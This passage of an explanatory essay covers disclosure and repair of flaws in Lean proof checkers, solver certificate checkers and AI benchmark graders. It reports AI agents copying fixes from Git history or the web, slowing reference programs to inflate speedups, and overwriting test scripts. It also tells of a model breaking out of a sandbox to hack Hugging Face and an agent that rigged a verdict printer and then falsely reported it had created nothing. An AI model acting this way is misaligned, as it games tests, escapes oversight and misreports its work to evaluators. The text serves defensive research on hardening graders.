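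The solution is to update only the program that gives the verdict. The model can keep writing proofs for the old Lean and the old library, and a repaired kernel or a current external checker can then recheck the finished proof terms. An honest proof should pass both the old and new checkers, whatever its theorems are called, so nearly all differences between their verdicts would come from repaired flaws. A current checker may not be able to read files exported by an old Lean. A benchmark owner who can't fix that could add the missing check to the old kernel's source code and rebuild it. Lean's developers could save many people this effort by publishing repaired versions of the few old releases that benchmarks use most, as WordPress did for its older series.

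A benchmark's owner who has saved every submitted proof can correct the whole ranking by rechecking them, which takes only computing time. If only the scores were saved, somebody would have to rerun the old models, some of which companies may have withdrawn. Owners should therefore store the proofs and report the original score alongside the number of previously accepted proofs that the current checker rejects. Readers could then compare new results with old ones and see how much the flaw had mattered.

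Companies also pin checkers in training, because they copy the same software to thousands of machines and want to compare one run with another. Replacing the kernel partway through a run should leave the rewards for honest proofs unchanged, so it disrupts these comparisons less than people might fear. Delaying the fix does more harm, because it gives the model more time to learn an exploit. Once the company repairs the checker, the exploit scores 0, and training discourages it as long as some of the model's other answers to the same problem succeed. But if the model already uses the exploit in all eight of its answers to a problem, they all score 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem about avoiding the exploit.

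A longer embargo does very little to protect benchmarks that pin an old version of a proof checker. Seven days of secrecy can protect people who update on the eighth day, but some benchmarks keep the same version for a year or more, and a prover exploited an old version of Lean that had been kept this way. Those benchmarks would be just as exposed if the exploit were published a month later. Maintainers could measure the problem by recording how many days pass between each soundness fix and its adoption by the main benchmarks. They would need only Lean's release dates and each benchmark's configuration files, and wouldn't have to wait for reports of attacks.

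## The case for relying on several checkers and on verified ones

Embargoes and quick releases shorten the time in which an attacker can use a known flaw. Lean's developers have also tried to make any single flaw less useful. If a false proof has to get past several separately written checkers, or one that has been proved correct, a publicly known bug in the official kernel matters much less.

### Rechecking a proof in another program

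Lean normally checks a proof in the same process that runs the author's code, and malicious code can tamper with that process. To recheck the proof elsewhere, a user runs lean4export, which writes every definition, axiom and finished proof term to a text file. An external checker then reads the file and checks each declaration against the ones before it, without running the author's code.

These files are large. Mathlib's export is 5.9 GB and has 112.1 million lines, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. Paulson considers stored proofs a waste of memory. Isabelle follows a design from the 1970s in which the programming language stops any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so Isabelle doesn't need to keep the proof. But this normally means there is no stored proof for a second program to check.

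Rechecking a file confirms that it proves its theorem, but the theorem may not be the one people wanted. Comparator addresses this by comparing two files. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which states the theorem, imports only trusted libraries and has "sorry" in place of the proof. The solution file contains the proof. Comparator exports both files and checks that the statement is the same in each, including the definitions behind its symbols. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs a kernel on the export.

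Rute's trick for proving that 1 + 0 = 0 fails this test because the plus sign in the solution refers to a different definition from the one in the challenge. The nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail because of its axioms. Trail of Bits noted that it depended on Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that Lean adds when a proof relies on compiled code. A post in the Zulip Chat Archive, the record of Lean's public forum, explains that Comparator is slower because it takes precautions that only very paranoid users need.

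The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that tests proof checkers. Its discussion thread (Breitner and Hanson, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*) opened in January, and a little over an hour later Hanson asked about an invalid kind of theorem declaration that nanoda accepted. The site had five checkers in February and 36 by late November, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by their speed on Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support.

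Anyone can download 140 valid and 97 invalid proofs from the Arena's site. The invalid ones include the Collatz exploit and those that Selsam reported in September, so the author of a new checker can test it against old attacks before releasing it. Each invalid proof can also be used to attack any checker that still has the flaw it exploits. The Arena's policy amounts to full disclosure, which is reasonable once the checkers that people rely on have been fixed.

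### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers would accept a given false proof with probability 1 in 100. The chance that both accept it is

P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)

Suppose checkers A and B each accept 1 in 100 false proofs. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both accept a given false proof is 1 in 10,000. If B's author copied part of A's code, and 30% of the false proofs that A accepts exploit that part, the chance is at least 1/100 × 30/100, or 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times higher. If B is a complete copy of A, the chance is 1 in 100 and the second check adds nothing.

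Lean4lean is close to the copied case. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda's author wrote his program separately, but it can still share mistakes with the official kernel. Between the Collatz report and mid-September, Lean's developers repaired seven confirmed soundness bugs. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the exploits for six of them and accepted the seventh. If nanoda accepted one in seven of the false proofs that fool the official kernel, a 1 in 100 chance of fooling the kernel would become a chance of about 1 in 700 of fooling both. Seven bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but 1 in 700 is much higher than 1 in 10,000.

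Programmers who work separately still tend to go wrong in the same difficult places. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The Arena's November results show the same pattern. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. Given how many mistakes each program made, there would be about four cases of two programs accepting the same invalid proof if the mistakes were unrelated, but there were 29. Six of these involved programs with closely related names, which probably share a design. However, six programs in five programming languages all accepted a single invalid proof involving nested inductive types, the feature behind the Collatz bug. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none of the invalid tests, so these results are little guide to how often the best checkers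 fail.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. An attacker who can run the checkers separately needs only about 200 tries on average, 100 to find a flaw in A and 100 to find one in B, if one file can exploit both flaws. The Collatz file combined two flaws in this way. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore describes accidents much better than deliberate attacks.

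A model in training will find it harder to exploit flaws in proof checkers if it is rewarded only when every checker accepts its proof. Fooling one checker brings no reward, so the model can't learn to fool them one at a time. Public bug reports weaken this protection, because an agent can read about each checker's flaws separately and then only has to combine the exploits.

### Checkers with a correctness proof

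If a checker couldn't accept a false proof, there would be no need to worry about whether several programs share a flaw. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented one such checker, Candle, which is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Kumar later published the false Collatz disproof. The team wrote Candle in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has also been proved correct, so the guarantee extends to the machine code.

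Lean had nothing comparable in July. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes trying to build an equivalent. On 30 July he asked Claude for a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The attempt also produced a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types out of five basic ones, and Breitner considers it a crucial step towards his next checker, con-leche.

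Con-leche is a Lean kernel written in Lean, with one proof that covers everything it accepts. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets every type as a set and every term as a member of its type's set. A proof of a proposition is then a member of that proposition's set, and the set for False is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

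This argument assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. A more practical worry is that a bug in the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, could have let a faulty proof through. Other checkers make that less likely. The Arena's valid tests include an export named after con-leche, apparently its own Lean code and proof, and 27 of the 36 programs accept it.

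The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the executable that Lean's compiler produces from it. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the Rust compiler or runtime has the same bug as Lean's. Running both programs protects well against compiler bugs, but not against a mistake in the consistency theorem, because con-ron's guarantee depends on that theorem too.

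Lean4lean should eventually give a different kind of assurance, because it follows the official kernel so closely that a correctness proof for it would also test the official kernel's design. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, throughout its release history. In October de Moura expected the verification to take a few more months. By 3 December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

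Lean now includes all of these programs. Version 4.35.0 introduced `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which limits the damage malicious code can do. With the `--paranoid` option, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel runs with stricter memory management and stops if it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

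The table gives the Arena's late November figures. The times measure total computing work, so a checker that uses several processors at once finishes sooner than its listed time.

| Checker | Language | Correctness proof | Time for Mathlib | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | No | 33.7 min | 97 |
| nanoda | Rust | No | 16.0 min | 97 |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress | 40.3 min | 97 |
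| con-leche | Lean | Yes | 17.0 min | 94, declined 3 |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes, through con-leche | 9.55 min | 94, declined 3 |

Verification did not make con-leche slow. In October, con-leche needed 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and by late November it needed about half as many as the kernel. The Arena's fastest program, nano-lean, took 63 seconds.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

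On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks that day with an AI coding agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof filled 61.6 GB. A development version of con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. Lean4lean reached its default step limit in five of the 175,187 modules, which then passed with a higher limit.

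The official kernel was still checking the export when con-leche finished. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. By then, several more checkers had accepted the export, including con-ron and the official kernel. Comparator and a separately written comparison mode in con-leche had both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. That definition is two lines long, and experts had examined it long before the proof existed.

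The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types. The bundled lean4lean couldn't read the core library of the older Lean version that Alpöge had used. Someone who ran only the bundled verified checkers would have had no verdict on one of the year's most important proofs. Software that runs these checks automatically should record "declined" separately from "passed" and "rejected". Treating it as a rejection would discard a good proof, and treating it as a pass would let an attacker get a false proof past the strictest checkers by adding an unsupported type.

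### Verified checkers for solvers

Solvers like cvc5, which wrongly told TBTL that an equation had no solution, can benefit from the same approach. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can test it. When it reports that none exists, there is nothing to test unless it also writes a certificate, a list of small steps that lead to a contradiction. Take four constraints:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
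4. not x or not y

The first step of a certificate derives x from constraints 1 and 2. If x were false, constraint 1 would make y true, and constraint 2 would fail. In the next step, since x is true, constraint 3 makes y true, and constraint 4 fails. The certificate names the constraints for each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be small enough to verify.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write two verified checkers for most of the certificate formats he studied. For each of these formats, the agents wrote a specification, a correctness proof and a slow checker in Isabelle. They also wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, which depends on the solver z3. To avoid trusting z3, Philipp used the new checkers to certify all 3,726 z3 answers that Verus had needed for 20 programs, including the fast checkers. Most of the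 other programs were small examples of his own, so this doesn't show how well the method would cover other people's code.

His tests found soundness defects in three existing certificate checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, lrat-check, accepted a certificate whose final step cited no constraints, so it could confirm that a problem had no solution when it had one. Philipp reported most of the defects to the maintainers on 18 November. Within three days, the developers of the solver clasp had fixed both of theirs, and z3's developers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. The maintainers of drat-trim, the project that includes lrat-check, had not replied, although somebody had already reported the lrat-check defect publicly and proposed a fix.

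Philipp's paper contains a short working example of each defect. Publication made an unfixed flaw easier to exploit against anyone who relies only on drat-trim. Someone who also requires a verified checker to accept the certificate is protected, and can use the example to find out which old results need rechecking.

When Philipp attacked his own system, the verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, but the tools around them had six gaps. An AI agent had changed the unverified code that prints the verdict, so the program could print "VERIFIED" for a certificate it had rejected. The agent wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Almost all of Philipp's agents used the same Claude model, and he warns that their errors are therefore not independent. He suggests having a different family of models write one checker in each pair. The same advice would apply to Lean,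 since Claude wrote con-leche and its proof.

### Disclosure when a verified kernel is available

A person who finds a new exploit for the official kernel can now run it through current copies of the other checkers before deciding whom to tell. If con-leche or con-ron rejects it, the finder has a good case for publishing the flaw at once and telling people to recheck their proofs with the checker that rejected it. A delay would mainly help people who ignore the standard advice. If every checker accepts the exploit, the flaw probably lies in something they share, and a short embargo is much easier to justify.

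The official kernel, lean4lean and con-leche all run on Lean's runtime, so a runtime flaw like September's reference-count bug could affect three of the five kernels at once. The other two are written in Rust, so a Rust compiler bug could affect both. The finder would then have to tell Rust's developers as well as Lean's, and the bug would put far more people at risk than just Lean's users.

Old copies remain exposed, and adding another kernel does little for a pinned benchmark if nobody updates that kernel. The community is discussing libraries of more than a billion lines, and the largest projects may have to do without the extra checks until Lean's developers build a more compact export format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed. In the meantime, a bug in the official kernel is as serious for those projects as it was in July.

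Verified kernels also don't check whether a statement means what its author says it means. Xena's post reports that of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, around 38 did not state their main theorem in that code. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Comparator doesn't catch a mistake that is already in the challenge file.

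A misleading statement in a published paper needs an immediate public correction, because readers may be relying on the result and an attacker gains little from knowing about the mistake. If the mistake is in a benchmark problem, however, every agent with web access could learn from a public report which problem has a trivial proof. The finder should therefore report it privately to the benchmark's owner first, and the owner should publish the correction with recalculated scores. Private reporting will matter even more for graders that nobody can formally verify.

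## The case for keeping grader flaws away from the models being graded

Graders are harder to verify than proof kernels because no formal rule settles whether a program does what a bug report asked for. But unlike Lean's developers, the people who run a benchmark control the computer the model works on, so they can decide what the model can read. They can therefore follow a different disclosure rule for graders, telling people about a flaw while keeping the report, the grader's code and the answers out of reach of the model being tested.

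The rule has to cover answers as well as flaws, because an agent that can look up the answer doesn't need to trick the grader.

### The SWE-bench history flaw

SWE-bench builds its tasks from bugs that people have already fixed. The agent gets a copy of the project from before the fix, along with its history in Git, a program that records changes to a project's files. In September 2025 a user reported on SWE-bench's public tracker that the copies also contained later changes. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* recounts that agents were searching this history for information about later versions of the code. One command lists every recorded change, including the one that fixed the bug. An agent that copied that change would pass the tests, and the grader would not detect the copying.

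The maintainers discussed the flaw in public. They had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They began distributing repaired environments and said that only a small share of runs, all by recent models, had used the loophole. Critics replied that this estimate came from a quick first search and that the team had no automatic way to check old runs.

SWE-bench publishes logs of the runs behind its leaderboard, so outsiders could check for themselves. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, gives this as a reason for other evaluators to share their logs. When CAISI searched its own logs, it found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later changes, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on.

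Two months after the report, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of all submissions to two versions of the benchmark. A script counted an answer as a match if it contained every changed block of the official fix, word for word. On average, 6.7% of the answers in a SWE-bench Verified submission matched, or about 34 of 500, and all but one submission stayed at or below 13%. The exception showed 78.7%, but its owner had uploaded 2,236 answers by mistake, and only 16 of the 500 relevant ones matched. The maintainers said they would ask for an explanation whenever more than 20% of answers matched. An agent could therefore copy almost 100 fixes exactly without triggering that request, and the script would miss any fix that the agent had reworded.

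Keeping the report private would have protected very little here, because agents had already found the history without a report. The flaw lasted longest among people who kept using the old environments.

### Taking away the web and the history

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer, was using copies made before the repair. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's 2026 audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. An auditing model read each run without being told whether it had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

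Cursor then deleted the history before each run, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the web except for sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, Opus solved about 637 tasks, about 401 of them (63%) with a retrieved fix. Under the stricter rules it solved only about 103 fewer. So it could apparently solve around three-quarters of those 401 without looking anything up, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat rose when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which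 makes the finding easier to believe.

A company's private code can leak answers in the same way. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* describes a benchmark built on the firm's own codebase. Composer 2.5 searched the project's proposed changes, downloaded the finished version and copied the fix. Blocking the public web would not have prevented this if the agent could still reach the company's repository.

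CAISI had found far fewer cases in 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 succeeded three times by looking up published solutions and o3 did so once. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. CAISI nevertheless decided to run its coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites, because they had also used the web legitimately, for example to read documentation. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes taking the same precautions. It blocks the network and deletes all history after the date of the original bug report.

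Instructions are a weak substitute for these controls. CAISI advises evaluators to state the rules clearly and enforce them, but Britain's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The controls also depend on the model staying inside its sandbox. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of one and hacked into the website Hugging Face to look for a benchmark's solutions.

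Running a test offline also cannot remove what a model learned in training. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little information that finding the edited files should have been impossible. They were still six times better at finding them on SWE-bench Verified than on comparable tasks from other sources, which suggests that they had seen many of the tasks before.

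### Asking developers to leave a text out of training

A canary string is a long random code that an author puts in a document so that AI developers can find it and remove it from their training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language-model tests. Its creators wanted the string both in the tests and in discussions of them. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own, so that a developer who filtered out documents containing it would exclude them too.

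It is not clear that this has worked. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 does so reliably. A model that can recite the string must have seen it somewhere, but possibly only in a blog post about canary strings rather than in the tests themselves.

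Google says it searches for the contents of benchmarks instead of filtering on the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method, because it catches copied test questions whether or not anyone marked them. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* argues for using both. The string has a clear advantage for grader flaws, because a bug report might explain how to fool a timer without quoting any test questions. A search for benchmark contents would probably miss that report, but whoever files it could add the string in seconds. Filtering on the string might also keep out text that encourages reward hacking more generally.

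But developers can ignore the marker. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it does nothing if a developer wants to train on benchmark data to raise a score. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough for others to judge how far the training and test data overlapped. A marker also has no effect on an agent that opens the page during a test.

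### Secret questions and secret graders

A benchmark owner can keep the test questions secret and publish nearly everything else. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics calculations, generates its 1,200 test items from a secret 32-byte key. Anyone can run a separate development set, but to get a score on the secret items, a developer must ask the owners to run the model. If the items leak, the owners can choose a new key and generate a new test with the same software.

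This design also partly addresses the complaint that outsiders can't check a secret test. The owners published hashes of the test items and of the software that contains the wording and the grader. If they later changed a question to favour one company, the hash would no longer match. Outsiders can't use a hash to tell whether the grader was right to begin with, but they can look for grading mistakes in the development set, which uses the same grader.

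Complete secrecy makes grader flaws harder to find and doesn't stop a model from discovering them by accident. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to cause a visible effect on a server. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent it an endless stream of random data, and the server stopped responding, which was all the grader checked. When CAISI searched its logs, it found several tasks with such loopholes, some of which more than one model had exploited. An outsider with access to the grader might have noticed the problem earlier.

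Published reports also help people who build other graders. The Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge*, a system for producing tasks like those in SWE-bench, removes later changes from the repository before the agent sees it. It also has a judge model review each grader. Its developers took both ideas from published work on other systems. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published logs that they were running SWE-bench Verified offline while CAISI was not.

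Solution files present the hardest choice because they are useful to evaluators but could also be used by the agents being tested. CAISI found that reviewing models detect cheating much more reliably when they have the intended solution to compare against. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers provide these files only on request, or make automatic copying difficult. The same restrictions would suit working exploits. They would slow down an agent that is only searching the web, but probably not one using the account of someone who has access.

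Delaying publication is the least tested of these measures. No published experiment seems to have compared graders whose flaws were announced immediately with graders whose flaws stayed private for a while. The value of a delay depends on how much a published exploit helps a model cheat beyond what it could do on its own, which recent work on repairing graders has measured.

### Three agents that repair a grader

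In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) wanted to find flaws before anyone had to report them. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without showing them the graders' code, and the models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A follow-up paper with many of the same authors counts the same 3,632 cheating runs but reports success on 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The true share is uncertain, but it is large on either count.

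Their method, the hacker-fixer loop, uses three agents. Before it starts, the solver has to complete the task honestly, to confirm that the original grader accepts a correct solution. Each round then works as follows:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts and sees a summary of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer reads the record of a successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. It can also decide that the hacker actually solved the task, in which case it changes nothing.
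3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.

The next hacker has to find a new way to exploit the repaired grader. The hacker can read the grader's code for most of the process, and fixers working on different tasks can share their repairs.

KernelBench was one of the test cases. It asks a model to write a fast program for a graphics chip (such programs are also called kernels, but have nothing to do with proof kernels). The grader checks the output and computes

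speedup = time for the reference program ÷ time for the submitted program

An agent can raise its measured speedup by tampering with the timer or slowing down the reference program. One hacker that had read the grader's code slowed down the reference program and scored a speedup of 93,862. Hackers without the code never found that trick in 49 attempts at the same task.

To test the repaired grader, the researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports, many from KernelBench's tracker. They gave each one to Gemini 3.1 Pro as a hint, and it produced 133 attacks. Of these, 62% got past the original grader and none got past the repaired one, even though the much weaker Gemini 3 Flash had done the repairs.

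The 0% result comes from a single task, though the other tasks use the same grader. The researchers also scored the same 133 programs against every version of the grader, so the attacker could not adapt. They consider this fair because a model taking a benchmark sees neither the grader nor its verdicts. That isn't true in training, so the result is better evidence about benchmarks than about training.

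The loop also produced a grader that rejected every honest solution in the test. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which didn't use the standard way of submitting graphics code, and the final grader blocked that standard way. One more repair relaxed two of the grader's checks and brought acceptance of Gemini's honest solutions to 98%, while the attacks still failed.

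The repairs worked less well on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and the share of honest attempts that the graders accepted also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. The hardest exploit to block left a program running in the background that waited for the test script to appear and then overwrote it. Its success rate fell from 87.3% to 72.9%.

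### What a published exploit is worth to a model

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that grades an agent's work in a fresh environment. When the agent finishes, the system copies over only the expected output files, so a background program the agent left running can't touch the tests. A repair loop then looks for remaining flaws. Every repair must pass a review, accept earlier honest solutions and let a new solver succeed without help. "Weak-to-strong" means that a weaker model makes the repairs and stronger ones attack the result.

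The researchers tested attacks on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, giving the attacker no help, a description of publicly known exploits, or the grader's code. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in each condition.

| Attacker | Grader | No help | Known exploits | Grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repaired | 7.8% | 2.3% | 49.3% |
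| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Repaired | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Repaired | 8.2% | 1.0% | 40.2% |

Published exploits helped two of the three models a great deal against the original graders. Against the repaired graders, all three did worse with the old exploits than with no help, perhaps because they wasted effort on tricks that no longer worked. This supports delaying disclosure until shortly after the repair is ready. The benefit of keeping exploits secret won't always be as large. In the earlier KernelBench study, Gemini succeeded in 76% of attacks without hints and 62% with them. Without a hint, a model can choose whichever trick looks easiest instead of having to make a particular one work.

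Hiding the grader's code made a larger difference, and it still mattered after the repairs. Claude Opus 5 fooled the repaired Terminal Bench graders in 12.1% of attempts without the code and 63.1% with it. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 81.1%. Much of a repaired grader's apparent safety thus depends on the model not having read its code. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their repaired graders, which will help other developers, but anyone who uses them should make sure the tested agent can't download the code.

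All of these attackers were told to cheat, so the percentages measure what a model can do with the information. They don't measure how often a model would look for it.

The repairs made the graders reject only slightly more honest work. With Claude Opus 5, the graders accepted 91.2% of honest attempts after the repairs, down from 93.1% before. When the researchers left out the checks on each repair, acceptance fell to 71.2%. Moving the grading to a fresh environment did the most to defeat known exploits. Without that step, those exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time after all the other repairs. The official Terminal Bench project has adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in its tasks.

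### Testing a grader before training starts

A company can also look for flaws before any model trains on the grader by fuzzing it, which means feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray altered correct answers, for example by putting the right number in the text but a different one at the end, then ran each altered answer through a buggy grader and a stricter one. Any answer that only the buggy grader accepts is a likely exploit, and the company can add a check for it before training begins.

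The buggy graders accepted 83.2% of wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of wrong commands to software tools and 55.7% of wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. Ray had planted the bugs and chosen alterations likely to trigger them, so these rates are weak evidence about graders in actual use. A test of math-verify, an existing open-source checker, is more informative. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but the model never marked it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the test set, compared with 90 for math-verify.

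Fuzzing can't help when the tests require something that contradicts the task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses Lean to find such contradictions. One agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of what the program should do. Another agent translates the tests into Lean. Lean's kernel then checks a proof that no program could satisfy both. On deliberately corrupted SWE-bench tasks, the best model for detection found 72.8% of the contradictions, and the best model for proofs certified 51.1%. A proof can still be misleading if an agent misread the task or the tests, and 52 of 60 certificates checked by hand were faithful. Of 22 contradictions from real projects, the tool detected nine and certified eight of those nine.

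Someone who finds a contradiction this way can report the faulty task without waiting for a model to exploit it. As with a misstated Lean problem, the report should go privately to the benchmark's owner first.

### No written policy for reporting grader flaws

No benchmark or evaluator appears to have published a policy for people who find a flaw in a grader, though a less prominent one may exist. CAISI explains in detail how to detect and prevent cheating, but it has no procedure for reporting a flaw in somebody else's benchmark. It comes closest when it suggests that benchmark developers publish the rules for running their tests, so that others can propose changes when they find a loophole. SWE-bench's written 20% threshold applies to suspicious submissions, not to reports of grader flaws.

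A policy could be short and mostly follow the rules for a proof kernel, with a private address for reports and a repair or public warning within about a week. The benchmark's owner should also search saved runs for the exploit, put a marker string in the published description, and offer the working exploit to other grader developers on request.

The policy should also require the owner to contact companies known to have copied the environments. Cursor was still using old copies of SWE-bench after the maintainers had published the flaw and its fix.

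## Whether secrecy still buys time

Keeping a flaw private for a week helps only if hostile users and their agents would not have found it in that time anyway. Linus Torvalds thinks they would. He wrote in May 2026 that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Supporters of embargoes reply that a report still tells an attacker where to look and what to try. Whether secrecy buys time depends on the flaw, and evidence from 2026 gives some idea of which flaws stay hidden.

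### What models find without a description

In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit few software flaws without reading a description of them. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 15 publicly known flaws in websites, Python packages and other real software. The agent had a browser, a terminal and five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when given their published descriptions and one (7%) without them. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one of those, so the descriptions helped it work out how to attack flaws as well as find them. None of the nine other models tested exploited any of the flaws, even with the descriptions.

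A year later the results were no better. In *CyberGym* (2025), GPT-4.1 triggered only 3.5% of the flaws when it had the code but no description of them.

Newer models do much better on some flaws. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, took six flaws that they linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and gave three public models the exact files that contained them. The models found the right flaw in six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six, including all three attempts at a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, where the code copied data of any length into a space of 128 bytes. No model found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in which a counter could reach the number that the program used to mean "empty". Each line of that code looks harmless, and the error appears only when a reader connects distant parts of the program. (The Claude result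 may not reflect Opus 4.7, the model named in the results, because the paper gives the identifier of the older Opus 4.)

Cheaper models succeeded far more often on another set. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that their company's AI scanner had already found. They gave each model the right files and four passes over each file. The best model found 65 of the flaws (68%), and all ten together found 85. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems. Because the set came from an AI scanner, it leaves out flaws that AI tends to miss. Some of the models may also have read about the flaws in training.

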